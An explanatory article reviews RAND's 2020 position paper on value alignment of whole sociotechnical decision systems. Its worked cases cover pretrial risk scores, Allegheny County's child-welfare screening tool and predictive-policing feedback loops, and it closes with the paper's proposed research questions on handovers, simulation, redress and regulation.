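# "Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems": RAND's case for aligning whole decision systems, not only AI tools

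## The paper, its terms and its map of a decision system

*Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020) is a five-page position paper on how to tell whether institutions that rely on algorithms act in line with the values of the society around them. Osonde Osoba, Benjamin Boudreaux and Douglas Yeung wrote it at the RAND Corporation, an American nonprofit that researches public policy, and presented it in New York in February 2020 at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The paper contains no new data or experiments. It draws mainly on existing fairness research to argue that software can respect a society's values while the court, agency or company using it violates them. It therefore calls for finding and repairing such failures across the whole chain of decisions, not only in the software.

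### What the terms mean

"Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems" defines *value alignment* as designing systems that meet their specific objectives while staying in line with society's broader values, such as fairness, privacy and safety. For example, a bail algorithm's specific objective is to predict who will miss a court date, but it should also respect values nobody wrote into that objective, such as not treating one neighborhood worse than another for no good reason. The paper calls a single piece of decision technology, such as a risk score or a machine-learning model, an "artifact", which here means the same as the plainer word "tool". A *sociotechnical system* consists of people, their tools and their surroundings, all interacting, such as a court with its judges, clerks, rules, jail and software.

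Society's values can also conflict, as fairness and privacy do in the paper's example. A model trained on data from few members of a minority tends to make more mistakes about them. The obvious remedy is to collect more data on them, but that raises their privacy risks. If a minority makes up 5 percent of a hypothetical city of a million, and a developer wants 10,000 records from the minority and 10,000 from everyone else, the database will include one in five minority residents but only one in 95 other residents. A leak is then 19 times as likely to expose any given member of the minority. Privacy engineering can reduce this risk, but someone still has to decide how much privacy a gain in fairness is worth, and the model can't make that decision.

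### What the authors were arguing against

In early 2020, a lot of work on value alignment dealt with one machine at a time. A few weeks before the conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, by the philosopher Iason Gabriel of DeepMind (2020), split the subject into two questions: a technical one, how to encode values or principles in artificial agents, and a normative one, which values to encode. Gabriel cared a great deal about society and wanted principles that people with very different beliefs could accept, but he still treated the agent as the thing to align.

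Osoba and his co-authors had more specific targets. One was the Moral Machine, an online survey in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Others were methods by which a machine learns what a person wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game together. Both score points according to the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences at the start, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does. A year later, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a more direct method, in which people compared pairs of possible robot behaviors and each answer updated an estimate of their preferences.

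These are sensible ways of getting preferences into a machine, but they don't cover a case where forty judges, a software vendor, a jail and a pretrial office all share one score. Likewise, a survey about whom the car should hit leaves out who sets the speed limit and who investigates the crash. The focus on agents has persisted. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026), a review article, describes value alignment as broadly understood to mean ensuring that autonomous artificial agents act in ways aligned with humans and their values. RAND's paper is about aligning a "system" instead, and most of its content follows from that choice.

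The authors came to the subject from public policy, which probably explains the choice. In 2017 Osoba and William Welser IV had published a RAND report on bias and error in AI, *An Intelligence in Our Image*. Osoba told Education Week (2017) that hardcore AI researchers had long dismissed bias as something engineers didn't need to worry about. He thought that was fine for "commercial toys", but not once people began applying algorithms to public policy.

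The main groundwork came in 2019 with a much longer RAND report, *Algorithmic Equity*, by Osoba, Boudreaux and colleagues. Its six authors collected ideas of equity from philosophy, law and computing, then worked through auto insurance, job recruitment and criminal justice, and audited the use of algorithms in part of North Carolina's criminal justice system. Their subject was already what goes wrong when *institutions* use algorithms, so the 2020 paper is less of a departure for RAND than it was for the alignment literature. (RAND's own history with risk scores goes back further, and is less comfortable. The paper's references include *Selective Incapacitation*, a 1982 RAND study in which Peter Greenwood and Allan Abrahamse explored how to pick out the most active offenders for longer sentences.)

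### Tool and system

The central claim of "Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems" is that "a fair or just sociotechnical system is the goal". A fair tool is worth having insofar as it helps make the system around it fair, and whether it does is a factual question that testing the tool alone can't settle. The paper supports this with two cases, one about child-welfare staff who overrule a risk score and one about predictive policing.

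"Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems" deals mostly with systems inside one institution. A reader can sort its material into a person working with a tool, the institution around them, and the regulator and public outside. The paper doesn't use this three-part division, and its argument needs only the distinction between the tool and the system.

"One institution" can cover a lot, though. In *Algorithmic Equity*, the RAND team counted whole criminal justice systems as social institutions, alongside markets and social media platforms. On that usage, a single institution can contain police, courts, prisons and a parole board, each with its own budget and database. This makes the whole institution hard to assess. APPR's *Guide to Pretrial Advancement Readiness*, a manual for courts from the initiative Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, warns that typically only law enforcement agencies can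 look up criminal histories, so even the office that fills in a risk assessment may have to negotiate for the records it needs.

### The decision pipeline

Assessing a whole system requires some picture of it, and "Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems" proposes a *decision pipeline*, a simplified map of an institution as a network. The nodes are decision points, where a person, a tool or both make a choice about a case. The edges are the paths that outcomes take from one decision point to the next. Someone drawing a pipeline lists the decision points, notes who or what decides at each one and with what information, and draws an arrow wherever the result of one decision sends a case on to another.

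Such a map is meant to show which decisions feed into others, so it needs far less detail than a simulation of a courthouse. It leaves out nearly everything else, including the judge's mood and the bargaining between lawyers.

Two nodes and one arrow are already enough for a useful estimate. New York City assigns defendants to arraignment judges more or less at random, and some of those judges detain people more readily than others. Koppel, Bergin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*, used this accident to measure what detention itself does, and found that any period of it raises the likelihood of conviction by 24 percentage points. Now suppose that a risk score moves the chance that a judge detains some defendant from 30 to 50 percent. The chance of conviction rises by about 0.20 × 24, or roughly 5 percentage points, although the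 score plays no part in the trial. (Strictly, the 24 points apply to defendants on whom judges would disagree, and not to people whom every judge would detain or every judge would release. But those are the defendants for whom a score could tip the decision.)

The authors give the map four uses: finding where automation fits, tracking performance, assigning credit or blame, and planning interventions.

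For the first of these, a more recent RAND report, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), shows what a survey of a whole system can reveal. It sorts AI applications by the job they do in the justice system. The more complex kinds seem to cluster where the stakes are highest, in risk prediction and surveillance, while agencies have been slow to use AI for scheduling and record keeping, where mistakes do less damage to people's liberty. Examining one product at a time would not reveal this pattern. TheOK scan includes pilots and products that are merely on sale, so it is more a guide to where AI could be used than a count of where it is.

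On the map, performance tracking means monitoring the outcomes of a decision point, which may have little to do with the quality of the tool used there. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases before and after a large Texas county introduced a pretrial risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but the effect was gone within two months, so an evaluator who stopped after the first few weeks would have reported a success. The same tool can also be part of different decision systems, because judges vary widely in how often they follow it. In RAND research that Warren and colleagues describe, 15 percent of judges followed the tool's recommendation less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time.

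The third use, deciding which part of the pipeline deserves the credit or blame for an outcome, is an old problem in AI. Marvin Minsky described it in 1961 in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an essay that the RAND paper cites and whose title it seems to echo. A chess program wins or loses after many small decisions, and you can't tell from the result alone which of them mattered. Researchers now study the same problem in teams of AI agents built on language models. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from the transcript of a run whose final answer is wrong, H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), where each hᵢ is the output of one agent at step i. Human annotators mark the earliest step e whose error ultimately caused the failure, and a method has to guess e. Step accuracy is the probability that it guesses the right step. Agent accuracy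 is the probability that it picks the right agent, which is easier because one agent may produce many of the steps.

This is hard even with a complete record. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 such teams, and their best method identified the responsible agent 53.5 percent of the time and the responsible step 14.2 percent of the time. Those figures come from the models of early 2025, and current ones may do better. The task is much harder in a court system, where there is no full transcript, the steps lie months or years apart, and nobody can mark the "right" final answer for a sentence or a parole decision. The definition also assumes that somebody made an error, so there is no e to find when an institution harms a person through a series of decisions that each look defensible.

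The fourth use, planning an intervention, depends partly on this sort of diagnosis, but the easiest place to fix a harm may be far from where it began.

### One defendant, from pretrial detention to parole

"Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems" uses criminal justice as its worked example, with a map that runs from pretrial detention through sentencing and treatment to parole. Risk instruments exist for each of these stages. A fictional man called Cole, who is not from the paper, will illustrate how a person goes through them.

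Police arrest Cole, 30, for felony theft. He has no convictions, but a misdemeanor charge from last year is still open. He missed a hearing in that case because the court sent the notice to an address he had left.

Before trial, the judge sees Cole's scores on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created it in 2013 from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions. APPR explains that only about half the cases were usable, because in the others the data were incomplete or the defendants had been in detention. Nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have come to court, so past decisions at this node had already filtered the data behind the tool. The PSA scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and uses a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new arrest for a violent offense. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the score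 for missing court rests on four factors: a pending charge, a prior conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an older missed hearing. Cole has two of the four, and both come from the same unfinished misdemeanor case. A local policy table turns his scores into suggested release conditions. The judge is free to ignore the suggestions, but in this story she finds the scores worrying and keeps him in jail.

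The next arrow on the map has the best evidence behind it. Koppel and colleagues found that detention raises the likelihood of a guilty plea by 23 percentage points. *The Pretrial Detention Penalty*, a meta-analysis, pooled 143 results from 57 studies and found the strongest effect on whether a defendant is incarcerated, medium effects on convictions, guilty pleas and dismissals, and a smaller effect on sentence length. The Council on Criminal Justice (2023) notes that all of those studies controlled for offense severity and criminal history. Judges may still detain people for other reasons that also make conviction more likely, so the New York result, where judges were assigned almost at random, deserves more weight than a result from one city normally would.

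Cole pleads guilty, and at sentencing the judge has a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may use COMPAS at sentencing only as advice, and not to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Suppose the score is entirely fair to Cole and the judge follows the ruling fully. Cole might still have avoided being sentenced at all if he had waited for trial at home, and an audit of COMPAS would not reveal that.

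In prison, staff use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) to choose Cole's treatment program. It covers work and housing as well as crime, and Cole lost his job and apartment while he was in jail, so he now looks needier than he did on the day of his arrest. The Salient Factor Score, which the US Parole Commission developed for federal prisoners, counts earlier convictions and terms of confinement. Cole has none, so a parole board with a scale of that kind would rate him well.

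Four years later, police arrest Cole again. He has since gained two of the seven factors on the PSA's scale for new arrests, a felony conviction and a sentence to incarceration. His missed hearing still counts on the scale for missing court, now as an older one. Part of this record may well result from one letter sent to the wrong address, even though no tool miscalculated. The cheapest fix is probably to text Cole a reminder of his hearing, at a point in the pipeline where no one consults a risk score.

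It is unclear how often real cases go like Cole's. The link from detention to conviction has solid support, and the link from conviction to later PSA scores follows from the scoring rules, but the step through job loss and treatment is only plausible. Warren and colleagues warn that upstream errors could spread from agency to agency in this way, but they call whether this happens in practice an open empirical question. Some people also leave the system without a conviction. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, judges granted 60 percent of prosecutors' motions for pretrial detention. APPR's *Pretrial research in 2025 covers broad array of system practices* summarizes a review that found that 43 percent of the people in those cases eventually had their cases dismissed or declined by prosecutors. A map that follows only the convicted would miss these people and the weeks or months that many of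 them spent in jail.

The map also starts too late, because it leaves out the police. Two of the PSA's three outcomes are arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, point out that most tests for racial bias in such instruments effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, despite longstanding doubts that they are. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests very well and still be wrong about who commits crimes. To show this problem, the map would need at least one more node, before the jail and the courtroom, for the officer who decides whom to stop.

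## Does a sound tool make a sound system? Two test cases

Osoba and colleagues rest their case on a short argument that they never write out step by step. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Every tool fills at least one role in a sociotechnical system.
2. What the system does to people depends on how its parts interact, as well as on each part's own qualities.
3. So a tool can be accurate, fair or safe by itself while the system that uses it is not.
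4. So anyone who wants a fair system has to assess the system, and not only its tools.

Hardly anyone would deny that tools have users and that the users matter. But these premises show only that a tool's good properties aren't *guaranteed* to carry over to the whole system, which would be true even if they failed to do so in just one institution out of a thousand. Testing brakes saves a lot of lives even though good brakes don't guarantee a safe drive. Auditing a whole court system costs far more than testing a piece of software, so whether it's worth the money depends on how often carry-over fails and how badly, which can't be worked out from the premises. Defenders of tool-level testing can also reasonably reply that testing a tool with its real users would reveal much of the interaction between them.

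The paper's argument depends heavily on its two examples. Each example supports the argument only if the tool is sound and the outcome is bad because of how the tool and its surroundings fit together.

### Overrides in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Staff decide, often without visiting the family, whether to "screen in" a call for investigation. Before the county introduced screening software in August 2016, they searched its records by hand. They were screening out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county Department of Human Services' web page about the software.

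The new tool gives each call a score from 1 to 20. As Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) explain in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*, the score reflects how likely the county is to remove the child from home within two years if it investigates. Each point covers 5 percent of the estimated risk distribution, so scores of 18 and above mark the riskiest 15 percent. The software labeled these calls "mandatory screen-ins", but supervisors could overrule the label and did so nearly 1 time in 4, some more readily than others. Decisions followed the score much less closely than they followed the risk and safety ratings that call workers entered before seeing it.

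Osoba and colleagues think the tool was sound and the problem lay with the people around it. They say the model was more accurate than what came before, and that staff overrode it at a "higher than justified" rate. Both claims are less well supported than they sound.

Chouldechova and colleagues had found two mistakes in their own earlier tests of the tool, which made the model look more accurate than it was. They had split the records randomly between training and testing, so siblings from the same call could end up on both sides. Because siblings tend to have similar outcomes, the training data in effect contained some of the test answers. The team had also picked the model's 71 variables using all the data, including the test set. With both mistakes fixed, a copy of the model scored 0.74 on a standard measure, the chance that a randomly chosen child whom the county later removed gets a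 higher score than one it didn't. A coin flip scores 0.5, so the model was useful but far from perfect. The same score also corresponded to different removal rates by race. Among investigated children with a score of 20, the county removed 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the White children. Better models were in development, but the supervisors were overriding the original one.

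Chouldechova and colleagues didn't go as far as "higher than justified". They called the overrides of the highest-risk cases "difficult to explain" and left open that some were right. The state had just set up its own hotline, whose calls the county handled differently, and the model might have become less accurate in use. Another reason to disagree with the score is that it doesn't reflect what the caller says, so a family with a long history can get a 19 on a call about something trivial.

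Two years later it turned out that some of the scores had been wrong. A glitch had caused live database queries to return zeros for certain inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did, in a sample of 11,802 calls. Staff investigated 66 percent of the calls that the software flagged as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those that it flagged in error. (The 66 percent includes the errors, so the rate for correct flags was higher still. It is lower than the earlier figure of about three in four, probably because this sample leaves out calls that the law obliges the county to investigate.)

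Staff did even better when the displayed score was too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. The county then accepted more than half of the families whose scores were too low for services, against 15 percent of the others, so staff seem to have noticed a real difference. They could still hear the caller and open the underlying records, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all three helped, though a study of past decisions can't show how much each mattered.

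The glitch is good evidence for looking at whole systems. A test of the software alone would have found wrong scores and predicted wrong decisions, many of which never happened. But the glitch also weakens RAND's argument that the overrides were a problem, because they helped protect families from a faulty tool. Osoba and colleagues partly allow for this in a footnote, which says that the effects of discretion aren't necessarily good or bad, but that is hard to reconcile with the paper's phrase "higher than justified".

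The glitch doesn't show that every override was right either. Staff still investigated most of the families flagged in error, and nobody knows how many of the other flags they were right to reject.

The evidence on race also suggests that a tool's faults need not carry over to the system that uses it. HRDAG, a nonprofit that applies statistics to human rights, reported bias in the tool in *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023). An Associated Press story on Medical Xpress (2022) described a study which found that the tool on its own, investigating about as many calls, would have flagged two-thirds of the Black children and about half of all the others. Yet Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in the county's screening decisions and home removals. These findings can both be true because Rittenhouse measured what the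 county did with the tool, not what the tool would have done alone.

### When staff see a score and don't follow it

The county's own evidence suggests that a tool can do good even when staff often overrule it, and that overrides are not mainly a sign of failure. The Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) found that staff identified more children who needed further help, without a substantial rise in the number investigated. Supervisors kept overruling the software's defaults after that, and "do so regularly", according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

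A randomized trial in Colorado gives a cleaner test. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported by phone to one county between November 2020 and March 2022. The team deciding whether to investigate could see a score like Allegheny's for only about half of the households, chosen at random. Teams recorded the score at least 73 percent of the time when it was available, but they didn't have to act on it.

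Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions with injuries. The statistical support for that is modest, since a gap this large would turn up about 7 times in 100 if the tool did nothing (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

Teams with the score achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring families more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, judging by their meeting notes, which refer more often to custody, siblings and recent changes. Grimon and Mills also asked whether a rule forcing investigation of high scorers would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, but only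 0.1 when they could. Teams that saw the score had therefore already gained most of what a mandatory rule could add. On this evidence, how often people follow a tool is a poor measure of how well the system works.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) are less optimistic in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. They studied a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, morning teams could see a risk score and afternoon teams couldn't. Using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, they report that access to the score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk referrals and assign more cases to a gentler track, but that these effects faded over time. They suggest that agencies might investigate every high-scoring referral unless the team explains why it shouldn't. This is close to the rule that Grimon and Mills found would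 add little.

The design is weaker than it first appears, though. The authors say that they compared how the morning and afternoon teams changed after the tool arrived, but their section on limitations concedes that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. What remains is mostly a contrast between two sets of teams that differed anyway. After the tool arrived, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, which on its face is the opposite of a tool reducing investigations. The Colorado trial deserves much more weight. (Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and helped build Allegheny's, and the Colorado trial belongs to a research program that she co-leads, so much of this evidence comes from people close to the tools.)

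### Patrols that produce their own data

RAND's other example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. This risks a runaway feedback loop, because officers find crime where they look and the software then sends them back there.

RAND's 2017 report *An Intelligence in Our Image* contains an early version of such a test case. Osoba and Welser simulated two groups of people with the same crime rate but different levels of police "vigilance", meaning the chance that police catch a crime. After each round, the software raised vigilance wherever crime seemed more likely or recorded enforcement was already high. Over 20 rounds, the gap in enforcement between the two groups kept growing, and each round produced more "objective" data to justify the next round of enforcement.

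Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain the mechanism with an urn. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the town's only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in.

Suppose that the areas have equal crime, that the officer finds a crime on one visit in ten, and that the records currently send 60 percent of patrols to A. The expected number of new records per day is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 from A and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 from B. A therefore produces 60 percent of the new records, and the records never provide evidence that the areas have equal crime. If the urn starts with n red balls for A and m black balls for B, A's share settles in the long run at a random draw from a Beta(n,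 m) distribution. Starting from six red and four black, that share averages 60 percent, but about a quarter of the time B ends up with more patrols than A. "Runaway" is a bit misleading when crime is equal, because the imbalance persists or wanders but has no built-in tendency to grow. It did grow in RAND's simulation, presumably because the updating rule there was more aggressive.

Unequal crime rates do produce a runaway feedback loop. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit to A turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to B. They wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would send about 48 percent to A and 52 percent to B.

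At these crime rates, no police department would last long enough to see that result. On average, A's records grow as the 10/11 power of B's. If the two areas start with equal files, B reaches 90 percent of patrols only once its file has grown by a factor of 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software gives old records less weight. In a simulation that used drug-use estimates for two Oakland neighborhoods and gradually discounted old records, the urn headed toward sending all patrols to one neighborhood within 1,000 days, when the right share was 56.7 percent.

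Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because those records arrive regardless of where officers are. Under a formula from Ensign and colleagues, with reported and discovered crimes weighted equally, the 10-and-11-percent example settles at 46.4 percent of patrols for A, just below the correct 47.6. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which they don't. Still, it suggests that the danger is greatest for offenses such as drug use, which police mostly learn about by looking for them.

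The proposed correction keeps each discovered crime with a probability equal to the *other* area's share of patrols and discards the rest. In the 60–40 example, A contributes 0.06 × 0.4 = 0.024 records a day and B contributes 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, so the split drifts toward even. This matches the paper's own rule of dropping 90 percent of the records from an area that gets 90 percent of the patrols. More generally, if A's share is s and the crime rates are λ_A and λ_B, the expected records are s(1 − s)λ_A and s(1 − s)λ_B, and their ratio depends only on the crime rates. The drift can be slow because the old records stay. A town with 600 records from A and 400 from B would still send about 59.5 percent of its patrols to A after 1,000 days. The correction adjusts only for where officers go. If they catch twice as much of the same behavior in A once they are there, the corrected data will show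 twice as much crime in A.

Osoba and colleagues conclude that a narrow focus on the current algorithm would not be enough to fix the problem. Yet the fix that Ensign and colleagues tried filters the data going into the software and leaves the police department as it was. They tested it on PredPol, a commercial system, without changing the program's internals, and its predictions moved to around the right level, though they stayed noisy. Someone had to look at the whole system to find the fault, but the repair was a change to the tool's input. One could even say that the tool was never sound, because it treated records from unequal patrols as a fair sample of crime. RAND's best answer is that testing the software on the records alone would not reveal this.

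Allegheny's designers faced a similar danger, that a high score could help bring about the outcome it predicts. They made this less likely by having the model predict removals from home, which hotline staff don't decide, and by withholding the score from the investigators who visit families.

There isn't much evidence on whether these loops occur in real police work. Ensign and colleagues write that researchers have "empirically shown" the problem, but the study they rely on, by Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016), is another simulation, which combined PredPol with Oakland's crime records and an artificial population of drug users. The closest thing to a field test is a randomized trial in Los Angeles, reported by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). The trial compared days when officers used PredPol's maps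 with days when they used maps from human analysts, and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol. The trial also didn't follow the same neighborhoods' data for years, so it could easily have missed a slow loop. It dealt with burglary and car crime, which police mostly hear about from victims. The loop has been proven in a model and is a plausible risk for drug enforcement, but these studies don't show it happening in a city.

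### Does the argument hold whatever one values?

Osoba and colleagues say that the case for a systems perspective holds "regardless of what value, theory of justice, or philosophy" a practitioner brings. This is nearly right for the basic argument, because any good property of a tool may fail to carry over to the system that uses it. Even someone who thinks it wrong to score families by computer, whatever the results, might want to know what the scores lead to, although no result would change that person's verdict on the tool.

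But the two examples are meant to show something going wrong, and judging that requires a standard: an override rate can only be "higher than justified" if there is a justified rate. For a White child with a score of 20 in Allegheny County, going by the 2018 figures, an investigation would be followed by removal within two years about 3 times in 10. A supervisor who mostly fears missing an abused child should investigate, while one who gives great weight to the harm of needless investigations might reasonably decline if the call itself sounds minor. The two supervisors can agree on all the figures and still disagree about whether the override was a mistake.

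The same goes for patrols. In the example with crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, sending every patrol to B fails badly if patrols should be proportional to crime. If the aim is to find the most crimes, it's the best policy available, finding 0.110 crimes per visit against about 0.105 under the proportional split. Osoba and Welser made much the same point in RAND's 2017 report, where they argued that an algorithm that keeps returning to wherever it struck oil before is working as it should.

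## The five research questions and what has been done on them

Osoba and colleagues admit that a systems perspective is hard to maintain. Research programs that start from one, "ours included", often end up using the map of an institution only to find individual algorithms worth auditing. They argue that researchers need better methods in five areas to go beyond this.

### What gets lost between a tool and a person

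The first area is transition costs, which are the losses that occur when a decision passes between a tool and a person. Osoba and colleagues suggest that the causes include distrust, cultural aversion, professional discretion and models that nobody can explain.

A useful answer would quantify how each handover affects outcomes. Suppose that, with the same number of investigations, a tool alone would find 70 of 100 children in danger, staff alone would find 60, and staff who can see the score would find 65. The handover then results in 5 fewer children being found than with the tool alone. If staff with the score find 75, the handover results in 5 more being found, because staff know things that the tool doesn't. The Colorado child-welfare trial comes close to measuring this, but no group in it let the tool decide alone, so it could only provide an estimate of what teams lost by going against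 the score.

Distrust of algorithms varies a lot with the setting. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) describe "algorithm aversion", a known tendency to prefer human assessments even when they are worse. But *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found that parents rated algorithms as fairer than traditional ways of allocating school resources.

A more mundane cause is the format of the score. *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense* (Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues, 2023), a RAND report that Osoba co-wrote, notes that people may not make good use of probabilities. The report's software mostly works with yes-or-no predictions, which are simpler. But with a cutoff of 50 percent, a candidate with a 51 percent chance of promotion gets the same "yes" as one with a 99 percent chance, and the person deciding doesn't see either probability.

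### Simulating people who adapt

People change what they do after a tool is introduced, so measuring a handover once isn't enough. Osoba and colleagues therefore wanted ways to simulate institutions in which people and organizations adapt to their tools.

RAND tried one later that year in *Policy-focused Agent-based Modeling using RL Behavioral Models* (Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues, 2020). Agent-based models simulate many interacting individuals, and modelers usually write each individual's behavior by hand or fit it to past data. The RAND team instead specified what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it values, then let it learn its behavior through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a reward.

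One test was a game in which 301 players repeatedly chose between two options, and those who picked the less popular one won. Three hundred players followed simple strategies based on the last two results, so the winning side repeated the cycle 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Each possible run of three results occurs once in that cycle, so a player who remembers the last three can always predict the next. The remaining player, a learning agent, did so perfectly, but it often played worse against 100 newly drawn populations. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 is enough to make some of its predictions wrong, because 0, 0, 1 is followed by 0 in the original cycle and by 1 in the swapped one.

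A simulated caseworker trained on one county's hotline could be wrong about another county's. The RAND team also concedes that such agents represent real people only if the modeler knows what those people value, which is hard to find out in a court or a welfare office. Computing power is less of an obstacle. *EconGym* (2025) compares economic simulators that range from ten agents to more than 10,000, but adding agents won't improve a forecast if their motives are wrong.

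### Redress when the tool is wrong

An institution can also accept that its tool will make mistakes and build good oversight and compensation around it. Osoba and colleagues think researchers neglect this option because they prefer to design a better tool. If an agency wrongly denies benefits to 1,000 people, halving the error rate still leaves 500 without their money. An appeals office that hears 800 of those cases and decides them correctly leaves only 200, although the 800 have to wait.

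This works only if people complain. For *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues at RAND surveyed 5,000 Americans about two stories. In one, an employer turned down a well-qualified applicant, and in the other, a state agency wrongly flagged an eligible unemployed worker's claim as possible fraud. (In a real case, Michigan's MiDAS system produced thousands of false fraud findings between 2013 and 2015, and correcting them took years.) For each story, the researchers randomly assigned respondents to read that either an algorithm or a human had made the decision.

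Among respondents who thought the benefits decision unfair, 87 percent said they would probably file a complaint or appeal if an algorithm had made it, compared with 80 percent if officials had made it. The figures for a lawsuit were 43 and 41 percent, too close to count as a difference. Treyger and colleagues conclude that algorithms don't seem to discourage people from seeking redress.

The comparison understates the difference, because 70 percent of people thought the algorithm was unfair, against 42 percent for the officials. Of everyone who read the benefits story, about 30 percent judged the algorithm's decision unfair and would probably sue, compared with 17 percent when officials made the same decision. In the hiring story, the shares were 16 and 6 percent.

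People who say they would sue may not do so. The survey also told respondents that the claimant was eligible, which a real claimant may struggle to prove. Treyger and colleagues add that legal redress requires not only willing complainants but also a legal right to contest the decision, and judges and juries who are as ready to find fault with an algorithm as with a person. The gap between appeals and lawsuits suggests that an agency should offer a cheap appeal, since a scheme that relied on lawsuits would miss more than half of those who felt wronged.

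### Regulation as a learning problem

Redress deals with harm after it happens, but a regulator can try to change what institutions do beforehand. Osoba and colleagues thought that complex technology was already straining regulators, and cited the Boeing safety crisis of 2019. They proposed treating regulation as a game that the regulator learns to play. The regulator observes an outcome within its mandate, such as fairness, and imposes penalties or offers rewards. The regulated parties take these into account as they pursue their own goals. The regulator then observes the results and adjusts, trying to find the policy that brings the outcome closest to its target.

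An invented example, not from the paper, shows how this can work. A lender's approval rates for two groups of equally qualified applicants differ by 20 percentage points. Closing r points of the gap costs the lender r²/2, so each point costs more than the last. The regulator charges t for every point that remains. The lender picks r to minimize its total cost:

r²/2 + t(20 − r)

It stops closing the gap when closing one more point would cost as much as the charge avoided, at r = t. A charge of 5 therefore leaves a gap of 15, and a charge of 20 closes the gap completely.

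A regulator that doesn't know the cost curve can learn about it by changing the charge, t. If a charge of 5 lowers the gap only to 17.5, closing the gap is twice as expensive as in the original example, and the regulator needs a charge of 40. One trial is enough only if the regulator knows the general shape of the curve. Otherwise it has to keep adjusting t. But the regulator can't learn from these trials what gap to aim for. If it cares only about the gap, it should close it completely. If it also counts the lender's costs, and thinks each point of gap does 8 units of harm, it should charge 8 in the original example and accept a gap of 12.

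Suppose the lender can also shrink the measured gap without changing the real one, by persuading weaker applicants from the disadvantaged group to withdraw before their applications count. Closing s points this way costs s²/8, a quarter of what it costs to close them for real. At a charge of t, the lender then closes t points for real and 4t through withdrawals. At a charge of 4, the measured gap is zero and the real gap is 16. The regulator wrongly concludes that fairness costs little and that a charge of 4 is enough. A higher charge wouldn't help, because there is no measured gap left to charge for. Even if stricter checks made withdrawals as expensive as real change, the lender would split its effort evenly between the two, and the measured gap would reach zero with a real gap of 10.

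Xufeng He simulated this problem in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), using markets of 80 firms that learn how close to a legal limit they can profitably go. The model separates each firm's real conduct from the signal that the regulator sees. When clear, machine-readable rules replaced vague ones, the share of firms actually operating just inside the limit rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent. The share that appeared just inside it in the signal rose from 28.1 to 40.3 percent, so a regulator who saw only the signal would think the increase was almost three times as large as it was.

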